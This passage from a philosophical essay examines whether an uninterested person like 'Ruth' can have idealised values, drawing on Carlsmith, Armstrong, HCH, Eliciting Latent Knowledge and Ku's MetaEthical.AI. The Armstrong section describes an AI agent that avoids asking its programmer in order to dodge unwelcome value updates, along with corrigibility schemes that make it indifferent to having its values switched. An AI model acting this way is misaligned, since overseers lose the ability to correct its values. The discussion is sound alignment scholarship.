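Carlsmith argues that nobody can accept all three judgements without preferring things in a circle, though he does not claim to know which judgement should go. Anyone who thinks they do this is wrong about themselves, and if they later use this imaginary policy to dismiss someone else's view about future people, they will be wrong about that too. Ruth escapes the circle if she is truly indifferent between all three worlds. But if she says yes to each comparison because she wants to get back to the boat, her half page describes circular preferences, which she cannot act on consistently.

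Carlsmith also thinks that people can care about something without feeling anything for it. His example is a man who is horrified to hear of a dog in a cramped metal crate but feels nothing for a pig in the same position, and who works out that he only pities animals his culture treats as important. The man might come to feel for the pig if he paid it closer attention, which Carlsmith calls "looking again". If he still feels nothing, he can stop eating pork because the pig suffers, and Carlsmith would count that as caring about it. On this view, a fully idealised Ruth would not have to find population ethics moving or even interesting. She could decide to give possible people some weight and write that down.

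Carlsmith admits that he has to assume a motivation somewhere. If someone says "whatever" to everything, the conversation ends, and he notes that this is a problem for moral realists too. His argument may still persuade more people than Michael Smith's or Korsgaard's, because many people who are bored by morality would dislike learning that they had been acting on a policy they had never examined. Ruth might be one of them, but if she is not, then on his account her boredom is not a mistake.

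### Whose values come out

Even if none of these arguments shows that every rational person would care, a designer could still make the idealised Ruth care. The designer would then have to explain why the result belongs to Ruth.

Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises this difficulty for idealisation in general. It makes sense to check that a watch has a fresh battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a fresh battery would not make the reading more correct. Subjectivists say that a person's attitudes make things good for them, so Enoch asks why subjectivists do not use people's actual attitudes. He suspects that they idealise the attitudes to get answers they already accept on other grounds.

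Sobel replies that information has a special role. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would be miserable together, wants a marriage she cannot have. When she learns what the marriage would be like, her desires can respond to the marriage as it would actually be. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the order, and they can do this without knowing which flavour the person will prefer.

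Sobel's defence of information does not extend easily to concern. Cleansing the palate helps people taste the ice cream as it is, whereas a drug that made everyone love vanilla would change the people tasting it. If the well-read Ruth already knows what a world of ten billion people would be like, adding concern changes how she responds to her forecast without improving it.

A defender of the addition might say that Ruth does not fully know what those lives would be like until she cares about the people living them. Carlsmith's remarks about looking again give this some support, and the forecast Sobel has in mind is meant to be emotional as well as intellectual. So a designer could fairly insist that Ruth imagine other lives vividly, which might well awaken some concern. But a person can understand someone's feelings in detail without wishing them well, as con men often do. If Ruth imagined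 all those lives as well as anyone could and remained unmoved, the designer could no longer describe her lack of concern as a lack of information.

Railton requires that a person's good not be intolerably alien to them. Sobel thinks an idealised desire can meet this requirement even when the person does not yet have that desire, as when a child who refuses a new food would love it after one bite. The child's love of the food comes from their own tastes, whereas concern added to Ruth would come from something else, so adding it seems to fail Railton's requirement.

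Enoch answered Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides overlook that idealisation can serve different purposes within a subjectivist theory. This helps here because removing Ruth's mistakes and giving her a new aim are different purposes, and a good reason for the first may not be a reason for the second.

The designer's choice of aim can settle the whole answer. Suppose one world contains a billion people whose happiness is 10 each, and another contains ten billion people whose happiness is 6 each. If the designer makes Ruth care about total happiness, she will prefer the larger world, which has 60 billion units against 10 billion. If the designer makes her care about average happiness, she will prefer the smaller one. Ruth's memories, character and love of the lake are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from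 the designer, who could have written the half page without her.

Adam Smith's spectator might limit this freedom, because the spectator's concern grows out of feelings people already have. But Ben-Moshe notes that spectators from different societies can disagree. Smith himself observed that manners admired in Russia would have seemed barbaric at the French court. Ben-Moshe's solution is a second, universal spectator who considers everyone an action affects, and so rules out practices such as slavery that a society's own spectator might accept. This gives a plausible standard for judging Ruth but does not make it her own. It also leaves open whether "everyone" includes people who will exist only if she wants them to.

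### A motive to learn also affects what a person learns

A more cautious designer might leave Ruth's values unchanged and add only curiosity about moral questions. Ruth would then study willingly, and her conclusions would seem to depend more on her than on the designer.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a reason to doubt that any such motive is neutral. He considers AI agents that learn their values from people while they work. Such an agent already has some values, and these affect what it is willing to find out. Giving it no values would not solve this, because it would then have no motive to do anything, including learn.

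His main example is deliberately absurd. An agent gives equal weight to two possibilities, that only baking cakes is good and that only causing deaths is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask its programmer which is right. Suppose it already expects the programmer to say cake. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5, because it still gives deaths half weight, so it avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would score 3 by asking and only 1.5 by not asking, so it would go to some trouble to ask, even though it expects the same answer.

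The agent in this example calculates correctly, but it avoids the question because it would rather stay unsure than learn that the harder option is the good one. Armstrong's remedy is to require that none of the agent's actions change, on average, how likely it thinks any set of values is to be correct. The requirement also has to hold given any particular fact, because otherwise the agent could still gain by avoiding statements such as "the good option is the hard one". He calls the basic idea "conservation of expected ethics".

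Armstrong also describes an agent that simply accepts changes to its values. Suppose it is maximising *u* and its programmers switch it to *v*. Its new score is then

*v* − E(*v* if the switch happens) + E(*u* if the switch fails),

where E stands for the amount that the agent expects. The subtracted term cancels what it would expect to gain from having the new values, and the last term makes up for what it would have expected under the old ones. Because the switch brings neither a gain nor a loss, the agent has no reason to prevent it or bring it about.

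Both designs stop the agent from steering its own education, but neither makes it want to learn. An agent of the first kind investigates its values only to act better, and if it could not affect the world, it would not care how its values changed. Armstrong thinks that designers may want to add a desire to learn, at least early on. He warns that the agent would then "fear" some lessons, such as those from a person likely to contradict what others had taught it, because it would feel that it was unlearning something.

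His results are about agents that maximise expected utility, which people do not reliably do, but the warning still makes sense for Ruth. If a designer gave her a love of moral inquiry, she might avoid the one guest who could convince her that her question was confused, or keep finding new difficulties so that the inquiry never ended. By giving her this motive, the designer would still have influenced her conclusions, though less obviously than if he had made her care about total happiness.

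### Asking the person first

The obvious way to make an added concern someone's own is to ask whether they want it. The nurse would probably accept more patience for moral theory, and Callard's music student would accept a greater love of music. The idealised person then cares more than the actual person does, but with the actual person's approval.

Ruth replies that she does not mind. If the designer asks whether he may take that as permission, she says she does not mind that either, and she will say the same about any further question of this kind. None of her answers gives him the authority he was looking for.

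He could consult an idealised Ruth instead, but he would first have to decide which one. A Ruth with full information but no added concern does not want any, while a Ruth with added concern is glad to have it and thinks the other is missing something important. Each approves of herself, so their approval cannot settle which should represent the actual Ruth. Ben-Moshe describes a general form of this problem, in which a standard for moral judgement needs a further standard to defend it, which in turn needs another.

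The designer might do better to ask about results. Ruth has no opinion about being given a concern for possible people, but she may have one about a future with four thousand new houses around the lake. If he tells her that a more concerned Ruth would choose this future, she may well object. That would end the regress, since she would finally have said something she means. But she would be refusing out of love for a quiet lake, the kind of attachment that the extra concern was supposed to outweigh.

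At this point, a supporter of the third view can overrule Ruth only by claiming that her refusal is mistaken regardless of what she would think of it after learning more. A moral realist can claim this, and so can someone who openly cares about possible people and wants Ruth's statement to reflect that. But neither should describe the result as Ruth's own idealised values.

### Whether people who reflected would act on what they found

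The third view predicts that people who reflected well enough would come to care about what they found. Writing for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good, and be motivated to pursue it, once very capable AI can do most of the reasoning. They think this is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions.

The motivation in question is a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Alice may help the poor because she cares about them, but she has this wider motivation only if she would change course on learning that something else would be better. Michael Smith thought the wider wish rather unattractive, a kind of moral fetish, because good people care directly about their friends or about justice. If he is right, a person could be admirable and still have no interest in the question of what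 is best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI advisers could clear up many factual disagreements and errors of reasoning, but they doubt that people would then follow the advice. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and to ask them how to act on that outlook rather than whether it is wrong. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that after countless years of reflection they would no longer think their partner mattered more than a stranger, but they will probably buy it anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of such reflection senseless, expect it to change nothing, or see their reflective self as an unwelcome stranger.

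An adviser could try to explain the reflective self's reasons, but arguments that persuade someone after a million years of reflection may have little effect in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. They expect such explanations to work mainly on people who already strongly want to defer to their reflective selves.

They reach a similar conclusion about the dispute over whether moral beliefs motivate by themselves. If moral beliefs do, as Michael Smith held, people can protect their other interests by not finding out what is right, as someone might avoid a lecture about giving to charity. If moral beliefs do not, people can find out what is right and carry on as before, as many people who believe they should give more already do. So even a proof that fully rational people would care would not show that actual people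 would become fully rational, or want to.

One argument for optimism is that people will be far richer. As wealth grows, a person can satisfy their own wants with a smaller share of it, so even a weak wish to do good might eventually direct most of their spending. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this seriously, but they point out that some selfish wants, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, may never run out. They also roughly calculate that today's billionaires, who together hold about $16 trillion, would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 per cent of that return. Billionaires may not be typical, and a world of much greater abundance could be different, but these figures are not evidence that wealth alone makes people care.

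Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people who care about different things. They think a fairly small minority who wanted to do what is best might achieve a great deal by bargaining with everyone else, if conditions were right and nobody made threats. For instance, most people might use the Milky Way for a comfortable, familiar utopia and leave the other galaxies to those who want as much happiness as possible. Ruth would be easy to bargain with, since she could promise not to object to billions of people elsewhere in return for a quiet lake, without first having to care about them.

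## The view that the procedure should be built to need less willingness

The fourth view leaves Ruth as she is and changes the procedure. Its supporters need not decide whether a fully rational Ruth would care about population ethics. They treat her boredom as a design constraint and look for a procedure that would still give a good answer if the reflector spent only an hour on the question, or no time at all. Someone or something else then has to do the rest of the work, and so gains some control over the result.

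### Letting interested people answer for everyone

The simplest design admits only people who want to take part and applies their conclusions to everyone. Unlike the restriction discussed earlier, which would leave Ruth without idealised values, this design gives her some by treating these participants' conclusions as a guide to what she would have concluded.

Suppose 1,000 people live around the lake and 300 of them are interested in a moral question with two answers, X and Y. Of these 300, 70 per cent favour X. The other 700 would rather not think about it, but if someone made them choose, 40 per cent would favour X. The designer hears only from the interested and reports 70 per cent support. If everyone were counted, 210 interested and 280 uninterested people would favour X, or 49 per cent of the population. Leaving out the uninterested therefore changes the majority answer from Y to X.

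That does not make 49 per cent the right figure. The interested may favour X because they have studied the question, in which case many of the others might favour it too if they studied it. But the temperament that drew the interested to moral questions may also have inclined them towards X from the start. If so, the 700 could read for years and still divide 40 to 60.

To find out, the designer could pick 100 of the 700 at random and persuade them to reflect, though paying them might change how they think. If support for X in this group rose from 40 to 55 per cent, reflection would explain half of the gap. The best estimate for the whole population after reflection would then be 59.5 per cent (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.55). With a sample of 100, the margin of error on the 55 per cent is about plus or minus nine points, so the designer might want a larger sample. Whatever its size, some uninterested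 people would have to do the work that the screening was supposed to spare them.

An easier repair, used by pollsters, is to give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented. Suppose that 80 per cent of townspeople and 30 per cent of people on the shore favour X, whether or not they are interested. If townspeople make up 80 per cent of the interested and 20 per cent of everyone else, that alone produces the 70 per cent support among the interested and the 40 per cent among the rest. Townspeople are 38 per cent of the whole population, and weighting the interested to match gives 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.3, which is 49 per cent again. This works because interested and uninterested people from the same place favour X at the same rate. If their outlooks differ even within the same place, the weights cannot correct for it. The weights also recover only what the population thinks now,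 which is not what people built the house to find out.

Screening for eagerness can also select people who have a stake in the answer. The contractor who hopes to build the dam will be very eager to discuss whether to build it. He cares about the question but is not impartial, so a designer who wants both qualities has to test for them separately.

### A short list of questions

Ruth might answer for herself if the questions were short enough. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes the personality-quiz design mentioned earlier as a decision tree of yes-or-no questions that a superintelligent adviser has written beforehand. Ruth could answer twenty questions at three minutes each and be back in her boat in about an hour. She wouldn't have to plan a course of study or decide when to stop. The design also helps people who start out keen but lose their way, because it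 has no pleasure simulations to get lost in and leaves no work to put off until the next morning.

However, haste makes the answers less reliable. Suppose a fairly attentive reflector gives the answer that fits her values nine times out of ten, and her slips are independent. She then has only a 12 per cent chance of answering all twenty questions without a slip. A slip near the top of the tree does the most damage, since every later question then comes from the wrong branch. The adviser could ask each question three times in different words and go by the majority, which would raise her chance of getting all twenty right to 57 per cent but take three hours instead of one. Repetition would also expose the coin-tosser, whose three answers to a question would all agree only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the attentive reflector.

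The larger drawback is that the person has less control over the result. Ruth might say yes to "Would it be good if there were more people?" and no to "Would it be good if more people lived around this lake?", so the type she ends up with depends on which question the adviser put in the tree. Adding a branch for "I don't mind" would bring back the problem of the two sisters' form, but leaving it out would force someone who finds the options equal to report a preference she does not have.

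Gloor objects that such a procedure gives people too little understanding to control the outcome, but he counts it as an advantage that a designer could build the tree to reliably avoid fanaticism and other unintended results. To do this, the designer must decide in advance which conclusions are fanatical and leave them off the tree. Someone who would have reached one of those conclusions after forty years of honest thought will instead be classed as the nearest permitted type. Most people would accept this if the missing branches all led to murder, but fewer would if the designer had also left out, say, giving almost everything to strangers.

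With little extra work, a designer could give the reflector back some control by describing the resulting type to her and letting her reject it. The nurse would read the description carefully and might well reject it, but Ruth would probably accept any description that mentioned the lake.

### Sharing the work among copies

Christiano has also proposed a procedure called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). A person receives a question and may pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who may pass smaller parts to further copies, and so on. Gloor counts it as a reflection procedure. Its environment is people thinking in boxes with various equipment, and its strategy is how those people work, perhaps with a manual from an overseer. HCH is an attempt to formalise a person's idealised judgement, which others could consult on all kinds of tasks.

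Dividing the work this way can greatly reduce the effort required of each person. Suppose each copy works for one hour and sends out five smaller questions, and this continues for four levels below the top. Then 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 people together do about twenty working weeks of work, but none works for more than an hour. This design suits the nurse, because she can put up with an hour of moral theory and each of her copies starts fresh.

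Each copy still has to cooperate during that hour. If every copy independently does its part properly 99 times out of 100, the chance that all 781 do so is roughly 1 in 2,600. This figure overstates the design's fragility, since many of the parts will not matter much and a copy who receives a strange answer can ask again. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because the copies are the same person in nearly the same situation and will tend to work or shirk together. That is reassuring in the nurse's case but not in Ruth's, because her copies are no keener than she is.

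Some moral questions may also be hard to divide into smaller ones. Most people recoil from replacing a small utopia with a world of barely happy lizards when they see the two worlds side by side. A copy asked only whether a lizard at happiness 2 is better off than a lizard at happiness 1 will say yes and have no reason to object. The person at the top might receive hundreds of sensible answers and lose the reaction that made the problem hard. An overseer's manual could tell copies to pass on a description of the whole problem along with their part of it, but the copies would then have more to read, and the overseer would be deciding which description they saw.

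### Asking people only about tomorrow

Ruth may not care about population ethics, but she cares whether she eats tomorrow. In an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) proposed a version of indirect normativity that starts from concerns like this. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is mainly about how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when people cannot check for themselves. For instance, a camera may show people living happily only because someone has pointed it at a video of them. ARC regards this open problem as central to making AI safe. In the appendix, they suppose that researchers have solved it, and ask how a person could then use an AI's honest answers to give the AI a goal.

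The AI considers many possible actions, each of which leads to a different possible world. Most of those worlds contain people to whom Ruth could hand over her decisions, usually versions of herself from the next day. She compares them by asking the AI simple questions about what has happened to them. If tomorrow's Ruth has missed a meal in one world and had dinner in another, today's Ruth will probably pick the one who had dinner. That person then picks a successor in the same way, with the AI predicting what she would say, and the process continues for a very long time.

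Let *u_t*(*h*) be how much the delegate *H_t* would like to hand over to a possible person *h*. The next delegate, *H_(t+1)*, is the *h* for whom this is highest. The AI chooses its current action by predicting how much the last delegate, *H_limit*, would like each option. If chance affected the outcome, each delegate would have to choose among probability distributions over people, and the procedure would need a rule for combining the opinions of everyone who might become a delegate. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think they or others can settle those details.

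People today can leave judgments about the far future to the later delegates, who have had time to grow and are supposed to form opinions about it that present people could not form or even understand. The AI keeps people safe, gathers resources that will be useful whatever they turn out to want, and waits for them to decide, so it does not need to predict those opinions in detail.

This suits Ruth better than a month in a house. She never has to take an ethics exam, and she already makes choices about her own next day. She isn't confined, so she has no reason for spite, and her ordinary life continues, with its illnesses and deadlines.

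The proposal assumes, among other things, that the participants are "basically reasonable" and can reason correctly about their situation. Ruth is reasonable enough, but the hope that later delegates will have opinions about the far future also depends on their being interested in it. If every evening for forty years Ruth chooses a Ruth who is well fed and has a sound boat, the last one may know the lake better than anyone alive but have no view about population and no wish to make the decision for which the AI has been gathering resources.

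Ruth could avoid this by delegating. Christiano, Cotra and Xu allow a person to hand the decision to someone who would decide more wisely, or even to a machine. Ruth could hand it to her sister, which requires her to care only a little about who decides. If she does not care about that either, the chain continues with her at the lake.

Long chains also let small mistakes accumulate. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Ruth picks a successor whose values have shifted in a way she would have hated, and that nobody later notices. Over forty years, the chance of this happening at least once is 77 per cent. *Eliciting latent knowledge* compares the process to a bucket brigade and describes the risk as essentially unavoidable, since anyone living an ordinary life also makes choices each day that affect who they will be the next. This seems a fair reply to someone who would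 prefer to do without AI, but it is less persuasive against a different procedure, such as one that asked a person a few large questions instead of thousands of small ones.

### When most versions of a person do not care

Christiano, Cotra and Xu discuss one kind of shift in detail, and their remedy matters for people like Ruth. Someone watches a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years later, the viewer sincerely decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer could not have spotted the manipulation beforehand or afterwards. But they could have watched many other advertisements, and beforehand they did not mind which. If nearly all the versions of them who watched something else think that a world of paperclips would be bad, the AI has grounds to distrust the one who disagrees. Their remedy is to go by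 what a person would conclude on average across the worlds that looked equally good to them at the start.

In three of Ruth's ten simulated stays, a rainy morning led her to study ethics, while in the other seven she rowed. She does not mind whether it rains that morning, so all ten worlds look equally good to her. Because rowing is the more common outcome, a rule for catching manipulators treats her interest in ethics as the anomaly.

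*Eliciting latent knowledge* recognises that the rule could misfire, though not in this way. Suppose that human beings need air of a certain composition, and that most other mixtures would slowly drive them mad without anyone noticing. An AI that averaged over every possible atmosphere would conclude that madness was the proper result of deliberation. The paper therefore treats the average as only a presumption, which an argument can overturn by showing that some unusual situation is the closest to the conditions in which people evolved.

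A defender of the three studious Ruths might argue that people need conversation to think, so only the Ruths who had someone to talk to were in a fit state to reflect. This has some force, since people have always worked out their values in company. But people have also always gone boating in good weather, so the human past doesn't make the rainy stays more normal than the dry ones, and the presumption in favour of the rowers would probably stand.

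### Whether people absorbed in their own lives can judge

In an online discussion of the new proposal, a critic of the 2012 version asked Christiano what he wanted to fix. He answered that the old definition was exact but very abstract, and that an AI clever enough to gain power might still be unable to reason about it. The old definition also relied on the decisions of imaginary people in unrealistic circumstances, who might therefore reach bad conclusions. The new version relies on easy predictions about people, and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make for its own purposes. Ideally, he wrote, nobody in the chain would be able to tell their life from a real one, so no delegate would conclude that they existed only to work out a utility function. That would remove the apathy a reflector might feel if they knew their world was hypothetical.

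The commenter doubted that the chain would stay among such familiar people. Each delegate chooses a favourite, and after many choices the favourite may live in a world the AI considers extremely improbable. An AI that seeks power has to understand likely futures, but it may have no practice with unlikely ones. Christiano said he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist, and that very alien ones scared him for several reasons.

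The commenter then asked how the AI could get the last delegate's opinion about what somebody long ago should do, when the delegate's mind will almost certainly be on "their own life and problems". The AI could copy the delegate, put the copy in a virtual room, explain the situation and ask. But the copy would know that it was not living a real life, which is the trouble the new version was meant to avoid.

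Christiano replied that the AI should ask people what they want their own future to look like. This resembles telling one's AI what to do next, except that people would be judging futures it could bring about. They would not need to care about anyone who lived long ago. But by the time they say what they want, the AI may be unable to provide it because it failed to gather the resources years earlier. The AI deciding now can predict this failure, so it discards that course of events and looks for another in which people can get what they ask for. People in the discarded future would not know that their requests had this effect.

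For example, when Ruth is thirty, the AI can either buy the land on the far side of the lake or let a company buy it. The AI predicts that at seventy she would ask for that side to stay wild, and that it could grant her request only if it had made the purchase, so it buys the land. Her request would be about her own surroundings, but it settles what the AI should do forty years earlier.

This reply shows how a design could get useful answers from someone with no interest in philosophy. Christiano did not claim that it worked completely. People may grow wiser and see that something in their past was bad. But if Ruth understands that reporting the sale of the shore would lead the AI to choose a different past, she will also understand that she might never meet the friends she made after thirty, and that she would not exist as she is now. She may then say that she is perfectly satisfied. Christiano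 distinguished two versions of this difficulty. Every approach has trouble correcting something that people regret about their own early thinking. The version more specific to his proposal is that people may dislike something the AI did early on but be too selfish to have it undone.

Christiano added that people might look for signs that a possible future was their own and prefer it for that reason. An AI that expected this would lose its incentive to gather resources for them, since they would approve of the outcome anyway. *Eliciting latent knowledge* separates the people who judge a world from the people who live in it, so that the AI cannot get a better judgement by making the inhabitants easy to please. Christiano did not think he could restore this incentive without giving up the separation. He also thought that many rival approaches had a worse version of the problem, because the people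 supervising an AI could rate their own world far above every alternative.

The design is appealing because it relies on an interest in one's own life, which nearly everybody has, instead of an interest in moral questions, which many people lack. This is also its weakness, because people who are strongly attached to their own lives have the most reason to hide a mistake that made those lives possible. Ruth's love of the lake makes her easy to consult about the future, but it would also make her unreliable on whether the last forty years should have happened.

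### Predicting the answer from outside

A designer could avoid all these difficulties of cooperation by having an AI predict the answer instead of asking anyone, as in CEV. This deals with spite, because nobody is held prisoner, and with endless delay in pleasant surroundings, because the AI can skip to the end of the reflection.

The earlier difficulty about CEV remains, because the AI has to decide how interested the predicted Ruth is. Suppose it makes three forecasts. With her actual level of interest, Ruth writes the half page. If she cared about the question as much as the nurse does, she would read for a month and conclude that more people would be a good thing. If she were as absorbed as the scholar of population ethics, she would study for decades and decide that more people would make no difference. All three forecasts could be accurate. More computing power would make each one more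 precise but wouldn't help the AI choose between them. If the designer sets the level of interest instead, it is unclear whether the resulting values are Ruth's or the designer's.

June Ku, who has developed and programmed a formal theory of ethics and of how thoughts get their meaning, offers a way to avoid setting that level. The theory supplies a goal for an AI without predicting how anyone would behave in a house. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* makes the simplifying assumptions that computing power is unlimited and that the AI has a complete low-level causal model of the world. The method derives what Ku calls a rational utility function from each person's brain. This is roughly the ranking of outcomes that the person's own standards of reasoning would support. The method then combines these functions into one for everybody. In *New MetaEthical.AI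 Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku likens the combined function to a centre of gravity between the individual ones and calls the details an initial prototype.

A commenter on the talk asked how the method would handle people whose status games make them want to freeze their moral views. Ku accepted that both biases and reasoning affect people's moral views, but replied that the method follows only correct reasoning. A person's current moral opinions and conscious desires, including a desire to freeze their views, count for little unless the standards they implicitly appeal to when they reflect would endorse them.

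Ku thought that such biases were a bigger problem for Christiano's 2012 proposal, which simulates the whole person. Designers would have to wonder whether their emulations were growing wiser, settling into their blind spots or slowly going mad in unfamiliar surroundings. Ku expected that clever safeguards could reduce these problems, but compared the safeguards to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to save a bad model of the planets. Ku thought it would be cleaner to work out exactly what good moral reasoning is and extrapolate only that.

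If this succeeded, Ruth's boredom would not matter. She reasons about what she owes her brother, so she has some standards, and the AI could follow them further than she ever will. But it is hard to say which parts of her are standards and which are interference. When Ruth shrugs at the question of future people, she may just be bored, or she may be acting on a principle that people should look after what is near them and leave remote questions alone. A theory that identifies reasoning in a brain has to distinguish these cases, because the shrug is part of her moral outlook only in the second. Ruth herself might not be able to tell them apart.

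Her standards could also fail to answer the question. Suppose the standards she relies on with her brother are keeping promises and not taking more than her share. She has made no promise to someone who does not yet exist, and that person has no share for her to take. Correct reasoning from these two standards may therefore give no answer in population ethics, and her values would then be under-defined there however well the AI reasoned.

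It matters whether the method treats that gap as indifference. If the combined function is a weighted sum, a person who ranks two worlds as exactly equal has no effect on the choice between them. That is the right result for someone who has reflected and does not mind. But if the AI treats Ruth's silence as indifference, other people's rankings decide the question as if she had agreed to abstain.

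The commenter also had a broader doubt about Ku's metaethics. Christiano's proposal leaves it to the reflector to work out what moral words mean and whether there are moral facts, and the commenter preferred this because Ku's stronger assumptions did not seem very convincing. A mistake in those assumptions would affect everyone's values at once, and no reflector would be able to notice it. Ku sympathised with the worry that such a system might be brittle, and suggested checking whether people's concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program, making the system show its work, and ideally giving it a theory that could revise itself. Ku would not fall back on trusting people, because even the most virtuous figures in history now seem to have had glaring moral flaws.

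Some of these checks would need a person to read the AI's reasoning. If the AI showed Ruth forty pages of reasoning from her own standards to a conclusion about population, she would have to care enough to find a bad step on page thirty. Other people could read it for her, but they might not know that she had never meant her principle about promises to apply so broadly.

### How anyone would know that a prediction was right

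A less ambitious designer might train a language model on what people have said and written, and ask it what each of them would think after reflection. The designer can easily test the model against present opinions by holding back some survey answers and counting how many it gets right. But this test shows little about how well the model predicts considered judgements. A program that just repeated each person's current beliefs would get every survey answer right, yet if 30 per cent of people would change their minds after reflecting, it would be wrong about all of them.

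To test the model properly, the designer would record its predictions, give participants time and help to reflect, and compare their later views with the predictions. Most volunteers would be people who like this sort of question, so the model could predict their views very well and everyone else's badly. To learn whether it could predict Ruth's views, the designer would have to find a fair number of people as bored by the subject as she is and get them to think about it anyway.

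## What studies show about who is willing to reflect

If almost everyone would reflect carefully given a quiet house and a good adviser, the four views would disagree only about a few unusual people. The disagreement matters much more if lack of interest is common and would persist during a stay in the house. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have measured several kinds of reluctance to think, but always in ordinary conditions. Participants had other demands on their time, and most of the tasks took minutes. Nobody had unlimited time, expert help or the final say over anything as important as a statement of their own values.

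People may refuse to think because they dislike the work, as with the nurse, or because the subject doesn't interest them, as with Ruth. Most of these studies recorded only that participants refused or that they disliked what they were doing, so we have to infer from the details which reason applied.

### Declining to look

Someone who wants to treat another person fairly should at least be willing to find out, for free, how their choice will affect that person. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) with a simple dictator game, in which one participant decides alone how much money they and a stranger receive. In the basic version, the dictator could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or choose $5 for each of them. Choosing the equal split cost the dictator $1, and 14 of 19 dictators (74 per cent) chose it.

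Other dictators saw only their own payments, $6 for option A and $5 for option B. They knew that the stranger's payments were equally likely to be the original ones or to be swapped between the options. If they were swapped, the stranger would get $5 from A and $1 from B, so A was better for both of them. Before choosing, the dictator could click a button for free to see which case applied.

A dictator who wanted to be fair had to click to find out which option was fair, but 14 of the 32 dictators did not. In the 16 pairs where the original payments applied, only 6 dictators (38 per cent) chose the equal split, about half the rate in the basic version.

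In a further treatment, two dictators chose at the same time, and the stranger did badly only if both chose the selfish option. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post about the paper, reports that each dictator was then much more likely to choose selfishly, and suggests this was because nobody could blame either of them alone. The same problem might arise in designs such as HCH, which divide a moral question among hundreds of copies of a person. Each copy might take less care because no single copy is responsible for the answer.

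The samples were small, but the main result has held up. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind repeat of the experiment that also controlled for other explanations. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Earth Notes' *General Bibliography (vu2023willful)*.

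A rough calculation suggests that many of the avoiders were not like Ruth. If the whole fall came from people who avoided the information, then about 39 of every 100 avoiders (15.6 divided by 40) would have acted altruistically if someone had told them the facts. Those people cared enough about strangers for the facts to change what they did. They may have avoided the facts for that reason, since a person who looks has to either give up the dollar or feel selfish. If learning about population ethics would not make Ruth feel obliged to do anything, she doesn't have this motive, and staying ignorant would only save her time.

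An uninterested reflector and one who fears a conclusion that would require sacrifice could therefore both spend the month on the lake. Better conditions might help the second. Vu, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, thinks moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and encourages them to avoid information. She suggests a less moralistic approach, though she says researchers still need to test it systematically. The adviser in the house could try this, or could present the main facts without waiting for questions. Presenting the facts unasked would reach the 39 in every 100, but it would also take away some of the control that Gloor wanted reflectors to have.

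Reflecting in company might make matters worse. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a paper on these experiments, points out that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. If a reflector surrounds herself with copies of herself, those copies are the peers most likely to share her biases.

The experiments measure how many people avoid morally relevant facts, not how many would avoid moral questions. Finding out that a stranger will get $1 takes a second and requires no change of values. Someone could click the button every time and still not want to spend an afternoon thinking about whether strangers matter as much as family.

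### How unpleasant thinking is

The nurse complains that moral theory is miserable work, and a large review suggests that people often feel this way about hard thinking. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 healthy adults did 358 different tasks, from sorting sounds to flying a simulated jet. After each task, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire that asks, among other things, how hard they had to work and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt.

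Tasks that people found more effortful also frustrated them more. On scales that run to 100, for every 10 points that a task scored higher on effort, it scored 8.5 points higher on frustration (95 per cent confidence interval 7.3 to 9.6). The average frustration score was only 34.6, so most of the tasks were far from unbearable.

David and colleagues then looked for conditions that might weaken the connection, including several that the house on the lake would provide. People in the house decide for themselves how to work, but the connection was about as strong in tasks with this freedom as in those without it. It was also about as strong in tasks with some practical importance. However, only 22 of the 358 tasks affected another person or some real outcome, and David and colleagues grouped these with 148 simulations and training exercises. Education made no detectable difference, although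 the estimate was imprecise. The connection was somewhat weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America, but still clear.

Such results do not show that every reflector will find the work unpleasant, however good the surroundings. David and colleagues compared the average ratings of whole tasks, so their figure does not show that a particular person feels worse when she thinks harder. Earlier research had found that some people are much more inclined than others to seek out and enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

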